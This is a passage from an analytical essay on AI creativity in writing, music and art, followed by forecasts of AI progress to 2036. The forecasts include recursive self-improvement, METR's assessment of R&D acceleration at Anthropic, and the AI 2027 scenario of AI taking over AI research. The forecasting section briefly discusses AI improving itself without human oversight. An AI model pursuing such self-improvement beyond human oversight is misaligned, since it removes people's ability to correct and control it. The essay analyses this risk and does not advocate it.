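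The experts' choices deserve more weight than the general readers' because of their training and because they agreed with each other more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.41 when judging the quality of passages from prompted models and 0.67 for passages from specially trained models. General readers scored 0.08 and 0.12, so much of their preference was individual taste.

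Still, the AI only beat talented young writers at imitating Han Kang, for which they were paid $75 a passage. Readers never compared the quality of an AI passage with that of the author's own. The scene details also came from a real passage by the author, which the researchers had kept out of the training, so the author had already decided what happened in it.

By 2026, it was no longer surprising that general readers preferred AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. With so many readers, the margin can't be luck, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages, and changing one or two pairs could have reversed the result. *AI or Humans?*, a March 2026 blog post, objects that Claude had picked the human passages and that some of them weren't especially good.

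The quiz also shows how far tastes can differ. According to *hot take problems with ai prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Times's comments on the answers described a line from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* as clunky: "As well ask men what they think of stone." The post calls it perhaps the strongest sentence in the quiz.

In August, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that human judges, who didn't know which stories were written by AI, rated human and AI stories about equally on most of eleven aspects of creativity. The AI stories scored higher on two, authenticity and elaboration. A tie like this means little without knowing how good the human stories were, and a typical set won't include work by a writer as good as Chekhov.

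### Pictures and songs

AI pictures reached a similar point earlier. In 2024, *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* reported that participants could not reliably distinguish AI images from human ones, and liked the AI images more. The blogger Scott Alexander ran a bigger test that year, in which about 11,000 people judged 50 pictures. The typical score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and professional artists did only a little better. The two best-liked pictures were both made by AI. But Alexander had chosen the AI pictures himself and avoided the glossy look that image programs produce by default, so the results partly reflect human taste.

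In classical music, a much simpler program fooled an audience in 1997. David Cope's Experiments in Musical Intelligence broke a composer's works into fragments and recombined them. At the University of Oregon, listeners heard a piece by Bach, one by the program in Bach's style, and one by the music theorist Steve Larson. Most thought that Bach had written the program's piece and that the program had written Larson's. The program needed Bach's scores to do this, and it probably could not have developed such a style without them.

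AI can now produce finished songs with singing. The streaming service Deezer reported in 2025 that 97% of 9,000 people failed to identify which of three songs AI had generated. If they had tossed a coin for each song, 87.5% would have failed. The extra failures suggest that listeners had the wrong idea of what AI music sounds like. The test also measured only whether people could recognize AI music, not how good it was, and most people couldn't tell a great string quartet from a competent one by the same composer either.

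### Prizes and charts

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart for country song downloads. Few people buy downloads any more, so a few thousand sales were enough. The same autumn, an AI-generated singer called Xania Monet reached a Billboard radio chart, which is harder than topping the download chart. Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet, writes Monet's lyrics and uses the program Suno to turn them into songs. In Sweden, a mostly AI-generated song became one of the country's most streamed in January 2026, but the industry body kept it off the official chart. These songs show that AI music can be popular, but they are weak evidence about whether it can match the best music, since most number-one singles don't.

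Judges award literary prizes for quality, but two prizes won with AI's help seem to be weak evidence that it can match the best writers. In 2023 a story that the Beijing professor Shen Yang generated with AI won second prize in a Chinese science-fiction contest. Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?* relays that Shen used 66 prompts over three hours to produce a draft of more than 40,000 characters, and entered an extract of nearly 6,000 after one of the judges encouraged him to. At least one judge easily recognised the prose as AI-generated, according to Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024). Rie Kudan's novel *Tokyo Sympathy Tower* won the far more prestigious Akutagawa Prize in 2024, but Smithsonian's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel* reports that she estimated only about 5% of its text came directly from AI.

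More recently, in popular fiction, an AI-generated novel won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in a contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. *AI novel that won literature contest has awards taken away* (Busby, 2026) reports that AlphaPolis then cancelled the planned book and manga because the novel's use of AI conflicted with the publisher's new rules.

The best-known case of 2026 is Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", which won the Caribbean category of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize but may not involve AI at all. The judges called its language "sublime", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*, but readers soon claimed to see signs of AI in it. Digital Today reports that Pangram, a detection program, classified the story as 100% AI-generated. The magazine Granta also put it through Claude, and Claude's assessment was that a human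 had almost certainly not written it unaided. Nazir insists that the story is his own work, and the Commonwealth Foundation has stood by him, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Granta's Sigrid Rausing said that perhaps nobody will ever know whether AI was used.

If Nazir wrote the story alone, the affair is a warning about detectors and gives no evidence of how well AI writes. If he didn't, AI prose impressed the judges of a serious prize, though only he would know how much he had shaped it. It is also hard to distinguish using AI from writing with it. The Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk said she uses AI in her creative process, then explained that she uses it to organise material and check facts, and that she did not write her next book with it.

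Even undisputed wins would be hard to interpret without knowing how many AI entries lost. If AI wrote a fifth of the entries to 50 contests and won only one contest, it would have won far less than its share.

### Whole books and new styles

A writer can show command of a voice in 450 words but can't plant a detail that becomes important 300 pages later. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend short passages as the building blocks of longer work, and thought in 2025 that it was only a matter of time before AI could sustain a long narrative. But a good paragraph doesn't guarantee a good chapter, and nobody has run a large blind comparison of whole AI novels with the best human ones.

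*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) suggests why chatbots may be poorly suited to writing novels. Developers train them to answer questions, clear up uncertainty and give information directly, but a novelist often has to keep things from the reader. One of the paper's tests checks whether a story explains things only when the scene gives it a reason to. All the models did fairly badly, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained specifically to write books did much better than those two, so at least some of the weakness comes from training that developers can change.

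Imitating a style is also different from inventing one. The specially trained copies of GPT-4o each needed a living author's complete works. A fair test of invention would be to train a model only on music written before 1908, when Arnold Schoenberg began to abandon the home key, and see whether it produces anything like his next works. This would test what Boden calls transformational creativity, and it resembles a test that Demis Hassabis proposed for physics.

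If a model did compose music as new as Schoenberg's, an audience vote would be a poor way to judge it. In 1913, a Viennese audience rioted at a concert Schoenberg conducted, during a song by his pupil Alban Berg. In a blind vote that night, the audience would have preferred more familiar music, such as waltzes.

### The same story again

Comparing one human story with one AI story can't show that the next hundred AI stories will be much the same. In the word test, GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70%. The most common word in people's lists was "car", at 1.4%. A list that included "ocean" could still earn a good score, because each list was scored separately.

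AI's literary writing is similarly repetitive. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a comparison of 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones, which found that the GPT poems used rhyme, four-line stanzas and the word "we" again and again. It also cites a study in which plot elements recurred across AI stories, while people rarely came up with the same ones as each other. Other work found that larger models' output sometimes varied less than that of smaller ones. This matches the opening example, where AI's average is high but its best work falls short because its stories vary so little.

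AI prose was still recognisable in November 2026. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the strongest language models could identify AI writing about as well as specialised detectors, and could often name the company whose model had produced it. A recognisable style isn't a fault in itself. The same models could often name the author of a human text, and a reader can spot Hemingway within a page. But millions of people use the same few AI models, so each model's style appears in far more writing than Hemingway's does.

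Much of the sameness seems to come from the later stages of training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), two families of models wrote 1,389 very short stories at different stages of training and judged each other's. The later training made the stories more predictable but barely increased the models' preference for predictable stories when judging. If this holds for stronger models, developers might get more variety by having a model write many drafts and choose among them, though it may not choose good ones.

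### Telling people who made it

People often like a work less when they think AI made it. In Porter and Machery's study, telling readers that AI had written a poem lowered its rating by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had written it. University of Michigan researchers found that people consistently judged the same piece of writing less authentic and less enjoyable if they thought AI had helped with it (*Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, 2026).

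However, *Know Your Author* (June 2026) found that author labels had no reliable effect on readers' ratings of short fiction. Stories averaged 4.72 when labelled as human-written, 4.52 when labelled as AI-written and 4.37 with no label. With only about 250 readers, the study could easily have missed a half-point penalty for the AI label, so it contradicts the earlier work less than it seems to. The penalty may also be shrinking as people get used to AI.

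Blind tests remove this effect, which is usually what researchers want. But a reader of a memoir about grief partly wants to hear from someone who grieved, so for that reader the label is relevant information rather than a source of bias.

### Whether art needs a maker

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, argues that AI can't supply what such a reader wants. His argument goes roughly like this:

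1. Art results from making a great many choices.
2. Someone who types a short prompt makes very few of them.
3. A program that makes the rest doesn't mean anything by them.
4. So what comes out isn't art.

Chiang, quoted by Willison (2024), estimates that a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices and a 100-word prompt about 100, which would leave 99% of the choices to the program. He doesn't think an artist can hand over the small choices and keep the important ones. He says in another passage that the artistry lies in the relationship between the large scale and the small (quoted by HearHere (2024) in *in interaction with others[ ]we bring meaning into the world*).

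The second premise holds for lazy uses of AI but not for all uses. Chiang himself discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. He grants, in a passage quoted in *A.I. and Art*, that someone who typed 100,000 words of prompts to get a 100,000-word novel might deserve to be called its author. He doubts that AI companies want to sell such a program, because the appeal of their products is that people get out far more than they put in.

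Only the third premise is left to show that the AI isn't the artist. A current model can write several versions of a scene, compare them and discard the weaker ones. This arguably counts as choosing, if choosing only means selecting among alternatives for a reason. Chiang also requires an intention to communicate something to someone. The philosopher Derek Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, argues that an AI, unlike a human artist, risks nothing with each decision.

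Not all critics who dislike AI writing accept this. Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees that AI poetry is bad but sees nothing in the technology that rules out good art. He finds it a mystery that AI has made so little progress there when it is clever at other things. Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, thinks AI art is real but not revolutionary.

In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Sean Dorrance Kelly says that novelty isn't enough for creativity, because a toddler at a piano can hit a sequence of notes that nobody has played before. A community also has to accept the new idea as good, and what it accepts depends on its history. Schoenberg counts as a great innovator because people came to see in his music a vision of what music should be, and Kelly doubts that a machine could offer such a vision.

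Communities can accept ideas from machines, though. Professional Go players adopted AlphaGo's moves without caring that it had no vision of Go. Kelly allows for something like this in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *A Philosopher Argues That an AI Can't Be an Artist*. He says his claim depends on our norms, and that people may come to see machines as so superior that they credit them with creativity. He thinks this would show only that we had lowered our opinion of ourselves, which makes it hard to say what evidence could count against his claim.

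The main reply to both Chiang and Kelly is that readers can judge the text itself. Nobody knows who wrote *Beowulf* or what the poet intended, but it is still a great poem. If a reader discovered that an AI had written their favourite novel, its sentences would still be just as good.

The history of forgery complicates this reply. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Vermeer, declared a newly discovered painting, *Supper at Emmaus*, to be a Vermeer masterpiece. Its reputation collapsed after Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had painted it, although the painting itself hadn't changed. Some of the fall was an overdue correction, because people now noticed how much the faces looked like faces from the 1930s. But much of it came from learning that van Meegeren had copied a way of seeing that Vermeer had worked out for himself. Even admirers of an anonymous work such as *Beowulf*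 assume that a poet wrote it.

Who made a work therefore seems to matter more for judging what its maker achieved than for judging how good the work is to read or look at. De Toffoli and Duede say something similar about proofs. In Chiang's view, an AI could win every blind comparison and still not be an artist, so none of the studies above could refute him, though they are relevant to a publisher deciding what to print.

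Another of Chiang's arguments depends less on definitions. In an interview with TU Dresden, he asks people to imagine a machine that makes a deeply moving picture whenever they press a button, and suggests that nobody could respond with rapture to every one. He may well be right, but someone who walked past a thousand Rembrandts in an afternoon would also tire of them, and that wouldn't make the last one a worse painting.

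### Judging without a verifier

The proof checker Lean can check most proofs in minutes, but somebody has to read two novels to learn which is better. Suppose each reader picks the better of two works 60% of the time and readers' mistakes are independent. A majority vote then needs about 41 readers to be right 90% of the time. If they read 250 words a minute and earn $15 an hour, which is about what Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their general readers, comparing two 450-word passages costs about $37, and comparing two 100,000-word novels costs about $8,200.

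Reinforcement learning can take many thousands of comparisons, so a developer could afford to train a model on readers' opinions of passages but could hardly afford to use their opinions of whole novels. The model might then write beautiful pages without moving the story forward.

Votes also fail when readers share a mistake, as they often do with new art. *Moby-Dick* sold only a few thousand copies in Herman Melville's lifetime, and critics took decades to recognise it as a great novel. Judgments that take decades come far too late to be useful in training.

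The cheapest substitute for human readers is another AI. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, AI judges strongly favoured AI stories that people had rated about the same as human ones, even though the judging was blind. For some qualities, the AI judge gave every AI story an identical score. Training a model on such a judge's scores would reward it for writing like an AI.

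The makers of the book-writing model don't trust AI judges either, so they have a language model pick out facts about a story and then apply fixed rules to decide whether it meets each requirement. This is more reliable than asking a model to judge quality, because picking out facts is easier. It can catch a character who dies in chapter three and appears alive in chapter nine. But a story can satisfy every rule and still be dull, and a good writer may break a rule on purpose.

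Experts are probably the best substitute available. Those in Chakrabarty's study agreed with each other enough for a model to learn something from their choices, and they disliked clichés that other readers didn't object to. But they were 28 people from similar American programmes, so a model trained on their preferences might write like a very good graduate of one of those programmes.

A developer could combine these methods by having an AI write 10,000 stories, using automatic checks to cut them to 100, and paying experts to read those. This should work well for finding good conventional stories. But if one of the 10,000 were as strange for its time as *Moby-Dick* was, the checks would probably reject it before any expert saw it.

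## What is likely over the next ten years

AI's remaining limits in theoretical work, laboratories and literature could disappear well before 2036. Forecasters disagree about how soon, and the pace of progress in 2026 surprised even some forecasters known for expecting it to be fast.

### How earlier forecasts did

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could build a system to do them within about a year if it chose to. For each task, the table gives the date by which the respondents' combined forecast put the chance of feasibility at 50%.

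| Event | Even chance by | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2050 | Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| A song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular star | 2028 | Most listeners failed an easier test, picking out the AI song from three |
| A story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | Within ten years | An AI novel won a Japanese publisher's contest |
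| Machines that could do every human job, AI research included | 2116 | AI does a growing share of AI research |

The forecast for mathematics was more than twenty years too late, even if we exclude the Riemann proof because a mathematician guided the search. The question was about long-standing problems in general, and OpenAI credits its models with proving the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991.

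The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had two more years of evidence but did little better. In late 2025, its typical member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened within the first year, which had about a 6% chance if the forecast is spread evenly over fifteen years.

The researchers' large error on mathematics doesn't justify moving every other forecast twenty years earlier, because mathematics has an unusually good verifier. The same researchers may be about right on songs. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2047, but it was 2116 for every *occupation*. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of that 69-year gap can't reflect what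 the researchers believe about AI.

People who expected fast progress have made mistakes too. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a commenter noted that by the project's own scoring, AI was speeding up research by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. A few months later, the project judged that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that swing was real progress, but some probably reflects how hard the speed-up is to measure.

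Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts later and then earlier. In early 2024 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2027, and by August 2025 he had moved to the end of 2029. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates aren't strictly comparable because they are for different events, but a forecast that shifts by two years within two years is not precise to the year.

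### What forecasters expect now

The shortest prominent forecast comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. It concerns two events:

- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the update's authors think this will probably happen in 2027.
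- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The second event is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but AI would only have to be better than the experts, not far better. It's unclear whether "virtually all tasks" includes writing a great novel, since the description of this AI also includes the ability to automate all white-collar work.

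As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported that their dates had barely moved. What changed their minds most was an outside study of Anthropic, published in November. They then used several methods to forecast the first event:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
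| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of a fuller model that match the November study | February 2027 |

Several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic or on the same study of that data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The last method gives a later date if its runs must also match a lower estimate for May.

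Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. "Superhuman AI" is vaguer than either of the events the AI Futures Project forecasts, so the two groups may agree less than their dates suggest.

Other experts expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to assign probabilities to three scenarios for 2030. In the fastest, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The panel gave this 23% on average and gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. These figures are a year old, and the panel might well answer differently after AI's results in mathematics in 2026.

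Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that sound judgement across the whole range of scientific tasks will stay hard for AI for about ten years, though they allow that AI may eventually manage it. They also quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise output by at most 0.9% over ten years. Acemoglu left out any effect of AI on science because he thought AI was unlikely to make large scientific advances within the decade. It has already made such advances in mathematics, but they have raised output little so far, so his estimate could still be right even though that assumption was wrong.

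Klainerman doubts that AI will sustain its own improvement, and compares the problem to making life in a laboratory. After seventy years, chemists can make many of a cell's components but can't get them to sustain one another. The comparison is a reasonable warning against assuming that useful parts will form a self-sustaining process. However, progress can speed up greatly while people still run part of the process, so the forecasts with short timelines don't depend on AI that can work without people from the start.

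### When progress feeds on itself

Good's argument that machines could design better machines now has a simple mathematical form. It starts from software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given set of computers. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. After one doubling of total effort, the AI workforce is 2^r times as large. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so compared with the one before it takes

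2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each is slower. Here are the results if the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Months for each of four doublings of total effort | Total months | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 87 | 4 times |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 31 | 64 times |

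If r is 1.5, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, because computers have physical limits and the easiest improvements would run out, which would bring r down. But the gains before then could still be enormous. If r is 0.5, progress continues but slows down unless the company keeps adding computers, as companies do now.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, but the range also includes values at which progress would slow down. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, though improving a chess program may be very different from improving a language model.

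Past progress could lead us to overestimate r, because some improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company that adopted the design while buying many more computers might credit all the gain to its researchers, but a feedback loop on a fixed stock of computers would not get the part that came from scale. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, when their computing power has hardly changed. He says this is a guess and asks the companies to publish the data.

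The value of r also depends on what counts as research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold, or about 5.5 doublings. If total research effort grew 16-fold over the same years, or four doublings, r would be about 1.4 with both gains but only about 0.5 without the data gain.

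So the forecast could depend on whether AI can improve data as well as it improves code. It might, since people filter and clean data with software, and Yang showed that a model could usefully generate some of its own training text. But Patel and Han worked at a small scale and used fairly easy tests, so the balance may be different in the largest models.

### The study of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, changed many forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October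 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (roughly 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

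It is also hard to tell a faster pace from a single jump. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10 points at once. Scores would rise by 20 points that year, although the underlying pace hadn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the scores of the public models alone, but says the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, redrew the graph and found that the data fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, which would still be a substantial acceleration.

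Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. He also says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

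One figure that did become public suggests that Anthropic's public account was somewhat low. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that this implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done, though some colleagues disagree. If coding took half of a researcher's time and each line of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would then take up all the time. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers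 can substitute code for other work. But it might also mean that AI writes longer code, or that researchers test many more ideas without finding many more good ones.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text before any reinforcement learning. It covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 14% a year afterwards.

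A faster fall in loss is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce as models grow. But it could have a cause other than AI doing the research. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that its president had described the spring 2026 model as two years of research arriving together. OpenAI could therefore have made quick gains by using computing power it already had.

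Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would amount to 0.044, and nine months at the new rate comes to about 0.117. By this rough calculation, the delay explains a bit more than a third of the fall. It could explain much more if the old rate was low because pretraining had stalled. It is not yet clear from the data whether the faster rate reflects a catch-up or a feedback loop, but it should fade in 2027 only if it is a catch-up.

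Pretraining loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend but two capability indexes do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone explains the mismatch, a sevenfold faster fall in loss is not evidence of sevenfold faster progress.

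### What could slow progress down

Companies can't keep increasing the computing power they use to train AI as fast as they have. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today, its computing power quadruples every year, and the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years, the largest run would use about a million times as much computing and cost about $33 trillion, more than a quarter of what the world now produces in a year. Growth has to slow well before then, even if power stations and chip factories can keep up for a while. If r is below 1, progress in AI would slow too.

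Money is less of a limit in the short term. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's growth has since slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Fortune. Growth of 47% a quarter is still almost fivefold a year. But no company can grow that fast for ten years, and investors could lose patience sooner.

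A second objection is that, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the measured gains are mostly on tasks with clear answers. By the weak-link formula, the remaining work would soon slow the whole process. Research taste is an obvious candidate for the bottleneck. In the typical run of the AI Futures Project's model that gives February 2027, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But in *TASTE*, even the best model did barely better than guessing. If *TASTE* is a fair test, the shortest forecast starts with AI's taste set too high. AI can partly compensate for poor taste by running more experiments, but experiments on large models use a lot of computing, so the first limit still applies.

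A deliberate slowdown could delay AI progress even if faster progress is technically possible. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and discusses OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. The AI Futures Project argues for a substantial slowdown, but its forecasts assume there won't be one. If an event had a 70% chance of happening by a certain date without a slowdown, and there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance would be 49%. Quoting the 70% as a plain prediction would therefore overstate the chance. A slowdown of a year or two would make a big difference to forecasts for 2027 but much less to forecasts for 2036.

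### Judgements for 2036

The case for large advances over the next ten years doesn't depend on r being above 1. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. At half the average pace of those four years, the next ten would bring more progress than they did. The recent acceleration is a reason to expect that much progress sooner, though limits on computing may prevent the pace from rising throughout the decade.

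Faster progress would not help every field equally. A company can judge an AI researcher by the models it builds, so AI research should improve quickly once AI has some taste. New theories and novels have no such measure, so progress there depends mainly on whether judgement learned in other fields carries over. In medicine, testing whether a treatment works in patients will still take years. AI should be able to write songs that please today's listeners sooner than it can establish a new style, because winning over other artists takes time even when the work is good.

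The probabilities in the last column are the author's judgements, not the output of a model or a survey. They allow for slowdowns, wars and regulation. They are also linked, so most of the others should rise if AI takes over AI research by 2030, and fall if it hasn't by 2034.

| Kind of work | State in December 2026 | What would have to change | Author's judgement for the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
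| Stated mathematical problems | AI settles famous problems, some by itself, but fails on most open ones | It would have to solve the hardest problems reliably without expert guidance | 95% that AI beats the best mathematician on most well-stated problems, for the same money |
| New theories | AI has produced powerful methods, but no generally accepted new framework | It would have to choose good questions and persist with ideas that don't pay off at first | 80% that there is at least one clear case; 65% that AI does this better than the best theorists |
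| Laboratory science | AI leads in predicting protein shapes and rivals specialists in designing binders | It would have to predict results better, and laboratories and trials would have to run faster | 85% that AI plans and interprets experiments better than the best scientist; 15% that medicine advances ten times as fast as before AI |
| AI research | AI has probably helped one company improve its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | It would have to judge which costly experiments are worth running | 85% that a leading company would rather have AI alone than the best human researchers without it |
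| Literature | Specially trained AI beats talented young writers at short imitations | It would have to sustain a whole novel, vary its stories and learn from something better than quick votes | 60% that critics, judging blind, rate the best AI novels as highly as the best new human ones |
| Music and art | AI songs and pictures often pass for human work and sometimes top minor charts | It would have to originate styles instead of imitating them | 90% that a mostly AI-made song is among a year's biggest hits; 50% that many human artists take up a style that AI originated |
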